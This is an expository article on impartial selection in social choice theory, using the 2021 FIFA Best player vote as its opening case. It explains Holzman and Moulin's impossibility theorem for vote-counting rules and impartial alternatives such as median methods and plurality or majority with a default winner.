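# Impartial selection: why a group cannot choose its best member by counting votes

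## The problem: voters who are also the candidates

Impartial selection is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into a collective decision. A group must give a prize to one of its members based only on their nominations of one another, and every member would like to win. A selection rule is impartial if no member's vote affects whether they themselves win. The problem also belongs to mechanism design, which looks for rules that still work when the people using them pursue their own interests. The survey *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) mentions conference awards, course grades, telescope time, loans for entrepreneurs and the papacy as prizes that competitors give to one another.

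### The best footballer of 2021

In January 2022 FIFA, football's world governing body, named Robert Lewandowski the best men's player of 2021. He had 48 points in FIFA's official table, and Lionel Messi came second with 44. Both men had a vote, Lewandowski as captain of Poland and Messi as captain of Argentina. Messi chose Neymar, Kylian Mbappé and Karim Benzema, in that order, and left Lewandowski out, according to Sports Illustrated's *How National Team Captains, Coaches Voted for FIFA Best Player Awards* (2022). Lewandowski put Jorginho first, Messi second and Cristiano Ronaldo third.

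Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022) open *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* with this episode and describe Lewandowski's 48 and Messi's 44 as votes, although they are points. Under FIFA's rules for the award, *Reglas de adjudicación de los premios* (2022), national captains, national coaches, journalists and fans form four groups of equal weight. Each voter names three players, who get 5, 3 and 1 points. Each group then ranks the players by their totals, and its first player gets 13 points in the final count, the second 11, the third 9, and so on. Lewandowski came first with the captains, coaches and journalists and third with the fans, which makes 13 + 13 + 13 + 9 = 48. Messi came first with the fans, second with the captains and journalists and third with the coaches, which makes 13 + 11 + 11 + 9 = 44.

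Neither man's ballot could have changed the winner. The captains gave Lewandowski 555 points and Messi 344, according to the totals Sporting News printed, and one ballot gives a player at most five points. Lewandowski therefore did not risk his own victory by voting for Messi, as Cembrano and colleagues write he did, although neither man knew the totals when he voted. Close finishes do occur under these rules. In the men's goalkeeper award that evening, Édouard Mendy and Gianluigi Donnarumma finished level on 24 points each, and the captains' votes broke the tie in Mendy's favour.

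Only Messi knows why he voted as he did. "The question has to go to him," Lewandowski said in Qatar Tribune's *Lewandowski dismisses Messi snub in FIFA Best voting*. Messi may have thought that Neymar and Mbappé, both club teammates, had played better. FIFA forbids captains to vote for themselves, but they can still use the next best tactic and give nothing to their closest rival. Whatever Messi's motive, the voting rule gives any candidate with a real chance of winning a reason to misstate their opinion, and nobody reading the ballot afterwards can tell whether they did.

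Other evidence shows that people act on this incentive. Olckers and Walsh cite research in which employees competing for a promotion marked down their coworkers, and laboratory experiments in which people who had made art or labelled envelopes sabotaged their peers' chances of a prize. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) notes that in scientific peer review, too, selectors who are also candidates have a reason to rank competitors low.

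### Agents, nominations and scores

The theory uses a simpler model than FIFA's rules, with no second-place votes and no separate electorates. Each member of the group is an *agent*, both a voter and a candidate, and *n* is the number of agents. Agents nominate other agents but may not nominate themselves. The *nomination profile* is the complete list of who nominates whom, and an agent's *score* is the number of nominations it receives.

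A profile is easiest to take in as a directed graph, with an arrow from each voter to each nominee. Here is one for three agents, adapted from Olckers and Walsh:

```
       a
     ↙   ↘
    b  ⇄  c
```

Agent a nominates b and c, who also nominate each other. The scores are 0 for a, 2 for b and 2 for c. (In the printed example c nominates a, but the tie that Olckers and Walsh discuss requires c to nominate b.) The *plurality rule* gives the prize to the agent with the highest score. If a coin toss settles ties, b and c each have an even chance of winning. But if c withdraws the nomination of b, b's score falls to 1 and c wins for certain, even if c believes that b deserves the prize.

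The literature uses two versions of the model. In the *single-nomination setting*, every agent nominates exactly one other agent. The mathematician Ron Holzman and the economist Hervé Moulin use this version in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (2013). If x_i is the agent whom i nominates, then the score s_i is the number of agents j with x_j = i, and the scores always add up to n. In the *multiple-nomination setting*, an agent may nominate any number of others, or nobody. Alon, Fischer and colleagues use this version in *Sum of Us* (2009). The graph above is in the second setting, because a has two outgoing arrows. Without the arrow from a to b, it would be a single-nomination profile with scores of 0, 1 and 2.

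The choice of setting affects both how hard it is to find a rule that works and how hard it is to prove that none exists. Three agents can produce 2³ = 8 different profiles with single nominations and 4³ = 64 with multiple ones. For n agents the numbers are (n − 1)ⁿ and 2 to the power n(n − 1). A rule has to give an answer at every profile its setting allows, so a larger setting has more profiles at which it can fail. Holzman and Moulin point out that an impossibility theorem is stronger, and harder to prove, when the agents have fewer ballots to choose from. The profile in which everybody abstains, and the graph has no arrows, exists only in the multiple-nomination setting. With single nominations, somebody always has a score of at least 1.

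Given a profile, a *deterministic rule* fixes the winner, while a *randomized rule* fixes only each agent's probability of winning. The natural measure of a randomized rule is the winner's expected score, which is the sum of each agent's score times that agent's probability of winning. In the graph above, the coin toss between b and c has an expected score of 2, and a lottery that gives all three agents an equal chance has an expected score of 4/3. Some versions of the model also let the group withhold the prize. For example, *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2019) defines a randomized rule as n + 1 probabilities, one for each agent and one for the case where nobody wins.

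The original papers use other words for these things. Computer scientists tend to write "mechanism" for rule and "indegree" for score. Alon and colleagues call an impartial rule "strategyproof", and Cembrano and colleagues call the two settings "plurality" and "approval".

### What an agent is assumed to want

An arrow in the graph records a vote but not the motive behind it. Holzman and Moulin make one assumption about motives, and the whole theory depends on it. They assume that each agent has a disinterested opinion about who should get the prize if it goes to someone else, and a selfish interest only in whether he or she gets it. In the FIFA vote, this would mean that Messi wanted to win, had a view on whether Lewandowski or Mohamed Salah was the better player, and had nothing to gain personally from one of them beating the other.

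An agent may selfishly want to be chosen or want not to be chosen, or may not mind. Holzman and Moulin have in mind tasks as well as prizes, and some people would relish a job that others regard as a painful chore. Under an impartial rule, no one needs to find out which preference an agent has, because an agent's vote cannot affect whether that agent is chosen.

Alon and colleagues assume that an agent gets a utility of 1 from being selected and 0 otherwise. They call this model "extreme" and present it as the limiting case of people who care a great deal about their own selection and very little about who else is selected. Under this assumption, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about ordinary elections, does not apply. By that theorem, if voters may rank three or more possible winners in any order, every deterministic rule either lets a single voter decide or sometimes rewards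 a voter for misreporting. This result depends on voters who might care about any difference between outcomes. An agent who cares only about being selected has just one reason to misreport, and a rule can remove it by making the agent's selection independent of the agent's vote. Real voters may also care about who else is selected.

An easier solution is to pay every loser as much as the prize is worth. Alon and colleagues mention this but don't pursue it, because money is seldom available in the settings they consider.

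The same division between interest and opinion makes sense well beyond prizes. *Impartial decision making among peers* (Moulin, 2010), a talk at a workshop in Düsseldorf, listed four decisions where it seemed plausible.

| Decision | Selfish interest | Disinterested opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a dollar | My share | How the others divide the rest |
| Awarding a prize | Do I win? | Who wins if I don't? |
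| Ranking by peers | My rank | The ranking of the others |
| A biased jury | Does one of mine win? | Who wins among mine, and who among the others? |

### From a dollar to a prize

Impartial division was studied before impartial selection. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) considers partners who must share a sum of money, such as a year's profit, when nobody outside the group can judge what each contributed. Each partner reports only what the others deserve relative to one another. The paper requires that a partner's report have no effect on that partner's own share, and that if some division agrees with all the reports, the rule must choose it.

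Three partners are dividing a dollar. Partner 1 thinks the other two deserve equal amounts, and partners 2 and 3 each think the other deserves twice as much as partner 1. The only division that fits all three opinions gives 20 cents to partner 1 and 40 cents to each of the others. De Clippel and colleagues proved that for three partners exactly one rule meets both requirements. It gives partner 1 the fraction 1/(1 + p + q) of the dollar, where p is partner 2's opinion of the ratio of partner 3's share to partner 1's, and q is partner 3's opinion of the ratio of partner 2's share to partner 1's. The other shares follow the same pattern.

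The proof uses the fact that, with three partners, changing partner 1's report alone can always bring the reports into agreement. The consensus requirement then determines partner 1's share. But partner 1's report cannot affect that share, so the share must have been the same before the change. The argument applies to each partner in turn.

This rule can leave part of the dollar unassigned. Suppose partner 1 reports that partner 2 deserves twice as much as partner 3. Partner 1 still gets 1/(1 + 2 + 2), or 20 cents, because the rule is impartial. Partner 2 gets 50 cents and partner 3 about 28.6. The total is 98.6 cents, so 1.4 cents go to nobody. With three partners, some waste is unavoidable whenever the reports conflict. With four or more, de Clippel and colleagues avoid it by cutting the dollar into n equal parts and setting a different partner aside for each part. The others divide that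 part by a rule that ignores the absent partner's opinion and may leave something over. The absent partner gets whatever is left.

A prize cannot be divided, and there are no leftovers. Holzman and Moulin call the problem of awarding one the indivisible counterpart of the dollar problem, and say that the rules that work for it look quite different. They had a working paper by September 2010, the month of Moulin's Düsseldorf talk. One question Moulin left open there was whether any impartial rule based on single nominations could give every agent some chance of winning and some influence on the result, without an extra nomination ever hurting the agent who receives it. The version published in *Econometrica* in January 2013 contained a family of such rules.

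Noga Alon, Felix Fischer, Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz had meanwhile reached the problem through examples from the internet. They circulated a manuscript in 2009 and presented the work at a conference in 2011. Fischer and Klimm (2013) credit the two teams with finding the limits of deterministic rules independently in *Optimal Impartial Selection*. Alon and colleagues' first example is a search engine that picks the top ten websites from the links between sites, when every webmaster can add or remove links at will. Their second is a recent race between celebrities to be first to a million followers on Twitter. Ashton Kutcher won, and they note that he could have improved his odds by following nobody. To cover cases like the top ten websites, their model allows any fixed number k of winners, and a single prize is the case k = 1.

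Both teams require impartiality but differ in what else they ask of a rule. Holzman and Moulin write down axioms that a reasonable rule ought to meet, for instance that an agent whom everyone else nominates must win, or that every agent's vote must affect the outcome at some profile. They then work out which axioms can hold together, either by finding a rule that meets them or by proving that none exists. Alon and colleagues calculate how close to the highest score an impartial rule is sure to come at the worst possible profile. They approximate because no impartial rule can always reach the highest score, whereas computer scientists usually approximate because the best solution takes too long to compute.

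Each approach can miss flaws that the other detects. The condition about an agent whom everyone else nominates no longer applies once a single voter dissents, so a rule can satisfy it and still choose badly when the leader is one nomination short. A guarantee about scores holds at every profile, but it measures merit by the number of nominations and doesn't account for how the rule treats the voters. A rule that always discards one agent's ballot may lose very little by that measure, but Holzman and Moulin would still object to it.

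## Impartiality, and why no count of votes can have it

### The definition

In the FIFA vote, the margin was too wide for either Messi's ballot or Lewandowski's to change the winner. Impartiality is a much stronger condition, because it must hold at every profile the setting allows, including close votes and implausible ones.

Holzman and Moulin state it for deterministic rules with single nominations. Write x_−i for the nominations of everyone except agent i, and f for the rule that turns the whole profile into a winner. The rule is impartial if, for every agent i, every list x_−i and every two ballots x_i and x_i′ that i could cast,

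f(x_i, x_−i) = i if and only if f(x_i′, x_−i) = i.

Once the others have voted, agent i has already won or lost, and i's own ballot cannot change that. But if i has lost, i's ballot may decide whether the prize goes to j or to k. Economists call a rule "bossy" if one person can change what another gets without changing what he gets himself, and they usually distrust such rules. Holzman and Moulin regard bossiness as desirable here, because under an impartial rule without it, nobody's ballot could change anything.

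Moulin's *Impartial Peer Evaluation*, the abstract of a talk, puts the definition another way. An agent's "option set" is all the outcomes the agent can still bring about once what the others have said is fixed. A rule is impartial if each agent is selfishly indifferent between all the outcomes in their option set. With a single prize, this means that i's option set either contains only i or doesn't contain i.

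An impartial rule therefore amounts to n yes-or-no tests, one for each agent, where the test for agent i uses only the other agents' ballots. Any one test is easy to write down, but exactly one of them must come out as "yes" at every profile, which is difficult because each test ignores a different ballot.

A randomized rule is impartial if each agent's probability of winning is independent of that agent's outgoing arrows, as *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* defines it. Alon and colleagues call a rule "universally" strategyproof if it meets a stronger condition, that nobody could gain even by knowing the coin tosses before voting. Suppose a rule tosses a coin, and agent 1 wins on heads after nominating agent 2 and on tails after nominating anybody else. Agent 2 wins whenever agent 1 doesn't. Agent 1's chance is one half whatever agent 1 does, so the rule is impartial,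 but it isn't universally strategyproof, because an agent 1 who saw the coin before voting could win every time. Alon and colleagues use the weaker definition for their impossibility results, which makes those results stronger, and point out that their own randomized rules meet the stronger one.

### How it differs from strategyproofness

Mechanism designers usually ask for strategyproofness, which means that telling the truth is always at least as good for an agent as any lie. Impartiality requires equality instead, so every ballot an agent could cast, true or false, must give that agent the same chance of being selected.

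In most problems, impartiality and strategyproofness are very different requirements. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a bid affects whether the bidder wins, so the auction is not impartial. It is still strategyproof, because a bid reports how much the bidder wants the object, and bidding more or less than that can only lead to a bad purchase or a missed bargain. A nomination is a report about somebody else and contains no information about how much the voter wants the prize, so a rule cannot base the voter's chances of winning on that.

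Alon and colleagues define strategyproofness as an equality, meaning that an agent's ballot cannot change that agent's own chance of winning, and note in a footnote that an inequality would be equivalent. Suppose that agent i wants the prize and could cast ballot A or ballot B. If A is i's honest opinion, strategyproofness requires that A give i at least as good a chance as B. If B is the honest opinion, it requires the reverse. The rule must meet both requirements, because its outcome depends only on the ballots cast and i wants the prize equally in both cases, so the two chances must be equal. Olckers and Walsh state that this argument requires an agent's utility to depend only on the agent's own chance of winning.

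That argument depends on the assumption that everyone wants to win. Holzman and Moulin do not assume this, since their agents may be choosing somebody for a chore. This is a second reason to insist on equality. If a rule only stopped agents from raising their own chances of being chosen, it would prevent manipulation for a prize but not for a chore, because an agent who dreads the job would look for a ballot that lowers the chance of getting it.

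*Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) gives the example of ancient Athens, where citizens voted on whom to expel from the city. A citizen who feared expulsion would sensibly have voted for someone likely to receive many votes, rather than for the person he thought most deserved to go. When a plurality vote awards a prize, a candidate who wants to win should instead keep his vote away from the front-runner. Neither tactic works under an impartial rule, because a voter's own vote cannot affect whether he is selected.

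Holzman and Moulin accept that a rule that ignores what people want may choose Jack, who would rather not win, over Jill, who would have liked to. Their rules aggregate opinions about merit and, by design, disregard this waste.

Under an impartial rule, every ballot is a dominant strategy, including a dishonest one. Agents have no selfish reason to lie, but they have none to be honest either, so the theory relies on them to report their disinterested opinions.

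Some authors use a weaker condition, described by Olckers and Walsh, under which an agent cannot affect his own result if all the others report truthfully. It is useful when the agents all know the same true ranking. If a and c both report honestly, and between them they put b below a and above c, the rule can place b second whatever b reports. Under the full definition, an agent cannot affect his own result even when the others are lying or mistaken, and no true ranking needs to exist.

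A secret ballot does not make a vote impartial. Moulin observes that confidentiality only partly relieves the conflict of interest, because an evaluator, Smith, will still consider how her report on Jones's work affects her own standing. Messi would have been spared questions about his ballot if it had been secret, but his incentive would have been the same.

### Five agents and a tie

Under the plurality rule an agent's vote never changes that agent's own score. It does change the scores of rivals, and only relative position counts. Take five agents in the single-nomination setting:

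- 1 nominates 2
- 2 nominates 1
- 3 nominates 1
- 4 nominates 2
- 5 nominates 3

Agents 1 and 2 tie on two votes each, and whichever of them loses the tie-break can win by changing its own vote. If the tie-break favours agent 1, agent 2 can switch its vote from agent 1 to agent 4. Agent 1 then has one vote, and agent 2 wins outright with two. If the tie-break favours agent 2, agent 1 can do the same by switching its vote from agent 2 to agent 4.

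| Scores | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 switches to 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 switches to 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both switch to 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The choice of agent 4 matters. A switch to agent 3, who already has a vote, would merely replace one tie with another.

Tossing a coin between tied leaders doesn't make the rule impartial. As with agents b and c in the earlier three-agent graph, either leader can turn an even chance of winning into a certainty by withdrawing its vote for the other. Both therefore have a reason to misreport, whereas only the loser did under a fixed tie-break. Withholding the prize after a tie also fails, since either leader could win by withdrawing the same vote.

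If both leaders act on the temptation at once, the prize goes to agent 4, whom nobody thought the best (last row of the table). A rule that isn't impartial can therefore do much worse than pick the wrong one of two good candidates. If agent 1 instead switches to 4 while agent 2 switches to 5, all five agents get exactly one vote.

Holzman and Moulin begin their general proof with that last profile. Suppose there are at least three agents, each with a score of 1, and the tie-break chooses some agent j. Agent j then moves his vote from the agent he was nominating to a third agent, k. Agent k must now win, because he has two votes and nobody else has more than one. Agent j has gone from winning to losing by changing only his own ballot, which impartiality forbids.

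In this direction the change hurts j. Read backwards, it is an ordinary manipulation: j trails k by one vote, takes his own vote away from k, and wins the tie that results. The proof also covers random tie-breaks. At the profile where all scores are 1 some agent must have a positive chance of winning, and that agent can reduce it to zero. (With two agents there is nothing to prove, because each has to nominate the other and only one profile exists.)

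### How close the contest has to be

Plurality fails only when the vote is close. Let M be the highest score, and suppose agent i has fewer than M votes. If i changes its nomination, one agent loses a vote and another gains one, but i's own score stays the same. The highest score can fall by at most one, and only if i had been nominating the sole leader. An agent two or more votes behind therefore cannot win by changing its nomination. An agent one vote behind can succeed only by moving its vote from the sole leader to someone with at most M − 2 votes and then winning the tie-break. An agent already tied for first can gain only by withdrawing its vote from another agent in the tie.

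*Characterizing minimal impartial rules for awarding prizes* (Tamura, 2015) uses this same condition. It studies a variant of plurality for groups that may give more than one prize. Under this variant, a runner-up also wins if they trail the sole leader by one vote and nominated that leader.

Narrow cases are common in small groups, though. In two of the eight profiles that three agents can produce, each agent receives one vote. In the other six, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the runner-up nominates the leader. If ties go to agent 1, only agent 1 can gain by changing its vote, and only at the two profiles where it is the runner-up. A random draw is a fairer way to settle ties, but it triples the number of profiles where someone can gain, because the runner-up can then turn certain defeat into a one-in-three chance of winning at all six.

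Voters also rarely know the totals when they vote, so they must weigh whether a dishonest ballot might help them against whether it might backfire. With single nominations it might backfire, because the vote has to go to someone. An agent who moves a vote away from one rival may put another in front, as agents 1 and 2 did when they both chose agent 4.

In the multiple-nomination setting, an agent can avoid this risk by naming nobody, which keeps every rival's score as low as that agent can make it and leaves the agent's own score unchanged. Under plurality, with ties settled by a fixed order or an even draw, no other ballot gives the agent a better chance of winning. Alon and colleagues made this point in their remark about Ashton Kutcher and Twitter. If all the agents reason this way, the graph has no arrows, everybody ties on zero, and the tie-break decides the winner without any information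 about merit.

An agent more than one vote behind still cannot gain, since even dropping several leaders takes only one vote from each. But a selfish voter doesn't need to work out whether the contest will be close, because naming nobody does the voter no harm when it isn't.

### Any other use of the totals

Plurality is only one way to pick a winner from a list of scores. A rule could instead give the prize to the agent with the second-highest score, or require a majority and otherwise choose a default agent. Holzman and Moulin's Theorem 3 covers all such rules.

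They call the property these rules share *anonymous ballots*. If each agent's score is the same in two profiles, the rule must choose the same winner in both. Voters can then put unsigned ballots into one box, and the tellers need only count how often each name appears. The rule must treat agents equally as voters, but not necessarily as candidates. For example, plurality with ties broken alphabetically has anonymous ballots, although it favours agents whose names come early in the alphabet.

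Tamura uses the name "anonymity" for a weaker condition, which requires only that swapping two agents' nominations doesn't change whether any *third* agent wins. His variant of plurality meets this condition but breaks the stronger one, because whether a runner-up wins depends on whom that runner-up nominated, and the totals don't contain that.

By Theorem 3, the only impartial deterministic rules with anonymous ballots are constant, meaning that the same agent wins however people vote. In outline, impartiality requires that agent i's ballot not affect whether i wins. Since the rule cannot distinguish i's ballot from anyone else's, other people's ballots cannot affect whether i wins either. The full proof takes more care because nobody may nominate themselves and the scores have to add up to n.

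The first step is to show that **whether agent k wins depends only on k's own score**. Take two lists of scores, s and s′, that give k the same score. Moving votes one at a time between the other agents turns s into s′, so we need only consider moving one vote from agent i to agent j. Choose a profile with scores s in which k nominates i, and let k switch to j. The scores are now s′. By impartiality, k wins after the switch if and only if k won before it. Because the winner depends only on the scores, k wins in every profile with scores s′ if and only if k wins in every profile with scores s.

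This requires a profile at which k nominates i. To construct one, we start with n ballots that carry the right number of each name. We give k a ballot naming i and hand out the rest so that nobody receives their own name. The marriage lemma, a standard result about matching, shows that this is possible unless some fourth agent h has n − 1 votes. In that case everyone other than h, including k, must nominate h, so k has no vote for i to move.

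Holzman and Moulin get around this by using a third set of scores. With four agents, let k be agent 4 and compare the scores (3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1, 0). Agent 4 must be nominating agent 1 in both, so it cannot turn one into the other by switching its vote. But it can reach each of them from (2, 1, 1, 0). Switching its vote from agent 3 to agent 1 gives (3, 1, 0, 0), and switching it from agent 2 to agent 1 gives (3, 0, 1, 0). Agent 4's result is therefore the same at all three.

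**Step two shows that the same agent wins at every list of scores.** Let i be the winner when everybody has one vote. By step one, i wins whenever i's score is 1. Suppose that another agent j wins at some list of scores s. Construct a new list in which i has a score of 1, j has the same score as in s, and the remaining votes go to the other agents in any way that brings the total to n. This is always possible, because j has at most n − 1 votes, which leaves at least one for i. At the new list, i must win because i's score is 1, and j must win because j's score is the same as in s. Only one agent can win, so no such j exists, and i wins at every list.

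### The proof for three agents

Three agents are few enough to check everything by hand.

| 1 nominates | 2 nominates | 3 nominates | Scores of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

For step one, we begin with agent 1, who has a score of 1 in the first four rows. The first and fourth rows differ only in agent 1's ballot, so by impartiality agent 1 wins in both or in neither. The same is true of the second and third rows. The first two rows have identical scores, so by anonymous ballots they must have the same winner. Agent 1 therefore wins in all four rows or in none. The two rows where agent 1 has a score of 2 differ only in agent 1's ballot, and so do the two where agent 1 has 0. Whether agent 1 wins therefore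 depends only on agent 1's score. Renaming the agents gives the same result for agents 2 and 3.

For step two, suppose that agent 1 wins at 1, 1, 1. (If another agent wins there, rename the agents.) Agent 1 then wins in all of the first four rows, which settles a good deal about the other two:

- Agents 2 and 3 both lose with a score of 1, because they lose in the first row.
- Agent 2 loses with a score of 2 and agent 3 with a score of 0, because of the third row.
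- Agent 2 loses with a score of 0 and agent 3 with a score of 2, because of the fourth row.

Agents 2 and 3 therefore lose whatever their scores, so agent 1 must also win in the last four rows, including the two where agents 2 and 3 both vote and neither nominates agent 1.

The check uses anonymous ballots only once, to connect the first two rows. Without that condition, a rule can be impartial without being constant. For example, a rule could give the prize to whomever agent 1 nominates. Agent 1 can never win, and the votes of agents 2 and 3 don't affect the result, so no agent's vote affects whether that agent wins. But this rule depends on knowing which ballot is agent 1's, so it chooses agent 2 in the first row and agent 3 in the second, although the scores are the same.

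### What the theorem covers

A constant rule makes voting pointless, so in practice Theorem 3 means that under any deterministic rule based on totals alone, some agent at some profile can gain by changing their vote. Sometimes only one agent can do this. Take the rule that gives the prize to an agent with more than half of all the votes, and otherwise to a default agent. Each of the other agents wins or loses on their own score, so they cannot affect their own result. But the default agent may hold the vote that would give a rival a majority, and can keep the prize by voting for someone else. Ignoring the default agent's ballot would fix this, but the tellers would need to know which ballot it is. The rules in the next section all use such information about who cast which vote.

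Impartiality is therefore in tension with the secret ballot. People usually want votes on their colleagues to be anonymous, with good reason, but an impartial deterministic rule needs ballots that show something about the voter, even if only the voter's department. The ballots need not be public, since a trusted official or a computer program can read them and announce only the winner.

Allowing multiple nominations doesn't make vote counting impartial, since the larger setting includes every single-nomination profile. The proof is even simpler there, because agent k can add or withdraw a nomination for another agent without moving a vote elsewhere, and the awkward case with n − 1 votes disappears.

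A randomized rule can be impartial while using only the vote totals. One such rule, which Holzman and Moulin call random dictatorship, draws one of the n ballots at random and gives the prize to the agent named on it. In the single-nomination setting, an agent with score s_i wins with probability s_i/n. Agents cannot nominate themselves, so their own ballots do not affect their chances. In the five-agent example, agents 1 and 2 each win with probability 2/5 and agent 3 with probability 1/5. The rule satisfies step one of the proof, because each agent's probability depends only on that agent's score. Step two no longer leads to a contradiction, because several agents can have a positive chance at the same profile as long as the chances add up to one.

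Step two also relies on there being a single winner. Tamura and Ohseto (2014) found in *Impartial nomination correspondences* that an impartial rule with anonymous ballots need not be constant if it may name several winners, but it still violates positive unanimity.

### Restricting whom each agent may nominate

Holzman and Moulin mention one way to avoid the impossibility while keeping a single prize, unsigned ballots and a deterministic rule, which is to limit each agent i in advance to a set M_i of permitted nominees. Step one of the proof requires agent k to be able to move a vote between any two of the others, and suitable limits prevent this.

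The simplest example is in the slides for Moulin's Düsseldorf talk. Agents are ordered by seniority, and each nominates someone more senior. The most junior agent who receives a nomination wins. Suppose agent 1 is the most senior and agent 5 the most junior, that 4 and 5 nominate 3, and that 2 and 3 nominate 1. Agent 3 wins as the more junior of the two nominees, and would still have won after nominating 2 instead. An agent wins by having a nomination when nobody more junior has one. Since agents can only nominate someone more senior, their own ballots can't affect whether they win.

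This is a poor way to find the best candidate. The most junior agent can never win, since nobody may nominate that agent. The most senior agent cannot nominate anyone, and the second most senior can nominate only the most senior. Worse, if agent 5 nominates agent 4, then 4 wins with one vote even if 2, 3 and 4 all nominate agent 1.

The *median methods* are a more balanced version of the idea. Moulin places an odd number of agents, at least five, at the points of a tree, meaning a network with no loops. Here is one for five agents:

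```
  1
   \
    3 — 4 — 5
   /
  2
```

Removing any agent from the tree leaves one or more branches, and that agent may nominate only members of the largest. If the agent in the middle has several branches tied for largest, the rule fixes one in advance. Agents 1, 2 and 5 are at the ends, so each can nominate anyone else. Agent 4 may nominate 1, 2 or 3, and agent 3 may nominate only 4 or 5. The winner is the median of the votes, meaning the agent whose removal leaves no branch with more than half of the nominations. An odd number of votes always has exactly one median.

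Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 nominate 4, agent 4 nominates 1, and agent 5 nominates 3. Three of the five votes lie in the branch to the right of agent 3, so agent 3 cannot be the median, and agent 4 wins. If agent 3 were free to nominate agent 1, the right-hand branch would keep only two votes, no branch from agent 3 would have a majority, and agent 3 would win. The restriction prevents this by keeping agent 3's vote in the same branch as seen from agent 3, so the vote never affects whether agent 3 is the median. The same holds for every other agent. Finding the median requires only the vote totals.

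Moulin's theorem states that these rules are impartial and have anonymous ballots, that an extra vote never hurts its recipient, and that an agent wins if everyone permitted to nominate that agent does so. In the tree above, each of the five agents wins at some profile. But an agent's position on the tree can matter more than its votes. If agents 1 and 3 nominate 4, agents 2 and 4 nominate 1, and agent 5 nominates 2, then agent 3 wins, although nobody nominated that agent.

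Agents also differ in how much say they have, and the designer can choose only which kind of inequality to accept. In a tree shaped almost like a star, nearly everyone can nominate freely, but the agent at the centre has a choice of only two names. In a tree shaped almost like a line, every agent can choose from roughly half the group or more, but fewer can nominate freely. Holzman and Moulin judged that the restrictions and unequal treatment limit the use of such rules, and left the details to their 2010 working paper.

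## Rules that achieve impartiality: default winners and districts

The median methods get around Theorem 3 by restricting whom each agent may nominate. The rules in this section let every agent nominate any other, but they give up unsigned ballots, so a vote can count differently depending on who cast it. Each rule has a default agent, who wins when nobody else qualifies.

### Two rules with a fixed default

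Holzman and Moulin begin with *plurality with default*, which stays close to plurality but compares agents in pairs, so that an agent gains nothing by taking a vote away from a rival. They fix a default agent i* and throw away i*'s ballot. Every other agent i then faces each rival j in a separate comparison, which leaves out the ballots of both i and j. Let s_i(−j, −i*) be the number of nominations that i receives from agents other than j and i*. Agent i wins if

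s_i(−j, −i*) > s_j(−i, −i*) for every j ≠ i,

and i* wins if nobody passes this test. The rivals include i*, who can still receive votes.

Agent i's ballot has no effect on whether i passes, because it cannot add to i's own score and the right-hand side of the inequality leaves it out of j's. Two agents cannot both pass, because each would need to beat the other in the same comparison. The default agent i* wins only if every other agent fails, and i*'s ballot does not affect whether they do.

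In the five-agent example from the previous section, 1 and 4 nominate 2, 2 and 3 nominate 1, and 5 nominates 3. Suppose agent 5 is the default. Without 5's ballot, agents 1 and 2 have two votes each and nobody else has any. The comparison between 1 and 2 leaves out their votes for each other, so agent 1 keeps only 3's vote and agent 2 only 4's. Neither beats the other, so agent 5 wins with no votes. The switch to agent 4 that helps under plurality achieves nothing here, because the vote it takes from the rival never counted in their comparison.

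If the rule left out only i's ballot when testing i and still counted j's, it would have two winners, because agent 1 would beat agent 2 by two votes to one and agent 2 would beat agent 1 by the same margin.

*Majority with default* applies the majority rule from the previous section without i*'s ballot. An agent other than i* wins with at least ⌈n/2⌉ (n/2 rounded up) of the remaining n − 1 votes. If nobody gets that many, i* wins. The threshold is a strict majority of the counted votes, so at most one agent can reach it, and no agent's own ballot helps that agent reach it. In the five-agent example, the threshold is three votes out of four. Agents 1 and 2 have two each, so agent 5 again wins with no votes.

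Both rules heavily favour the default agent. With five agents, the four non-default agents can vote in 256 ways. The default agent wins in 192 of them under plurality with default and in 240 under majority with default, where a non-default agent needs the votes of the other three non-default agents to win. Holzman and Moulin note that majority with default chooses the default agent whenever plurality with default does. The winner under majority with default can have about n/2 fewer votes than the highest-scoring agent, a loss that Cembrano and colleagues use as a benchmark for other rules.

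A lottery can share the default winner's advantage among the agents. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) uses one to complete rules that sometimes choose nobody. The procedure draws an agent at random, deletes that agent's ballot and runs the incomplete rule on the remaining ballots. If the rule selects no one, the drawn agent wins. The paper proves that the completed rule is impartial if the original rule is. The drawn agent can't influence whether the rule selects no one, because their ballot has been deleted, and everyone else wins only if the original rule selects them.

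### What each rule gets wrong

Holzman and Moulin call plurality with default "unpalatable" for three reasons, and they turn each into a condition that a better rule should meet.

The *no dummy* condition requires that every agent be able to change the winner at some profile by changing its vote. Both of the rules above fail it because they ignore the ballot of the default agent, i*.

The default agent can also win without any support, as in the example. This violates *negative unanimity*, which requires that an agent nobody nominates does not win.

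The third reason is that an additional vote can hurt the default agent. *Monotonicity* requires that if an agent wins, and somebody else switches their vote to that agent, the agent still wins. Holzman and Moulin show that plurality with default violates it, using five agents with agent 5 as the default. Agents 1 and 3 nominate 2, and agents 2 and 4 nominate 1, so 1 and 2 tie and agent 5 wins. If agent 3 instead nominates 5, agent 1 beats agent 2 by one vote to zero, ignoring their votes for each other. Agent 1 also beats agent 5 by two votes to one, and agents 3 and 4 have no votes, so agent 1 wins. Agent 5 loses after gaining a vote because agent 3's switch took a vote from agent 2 and broke the tie.

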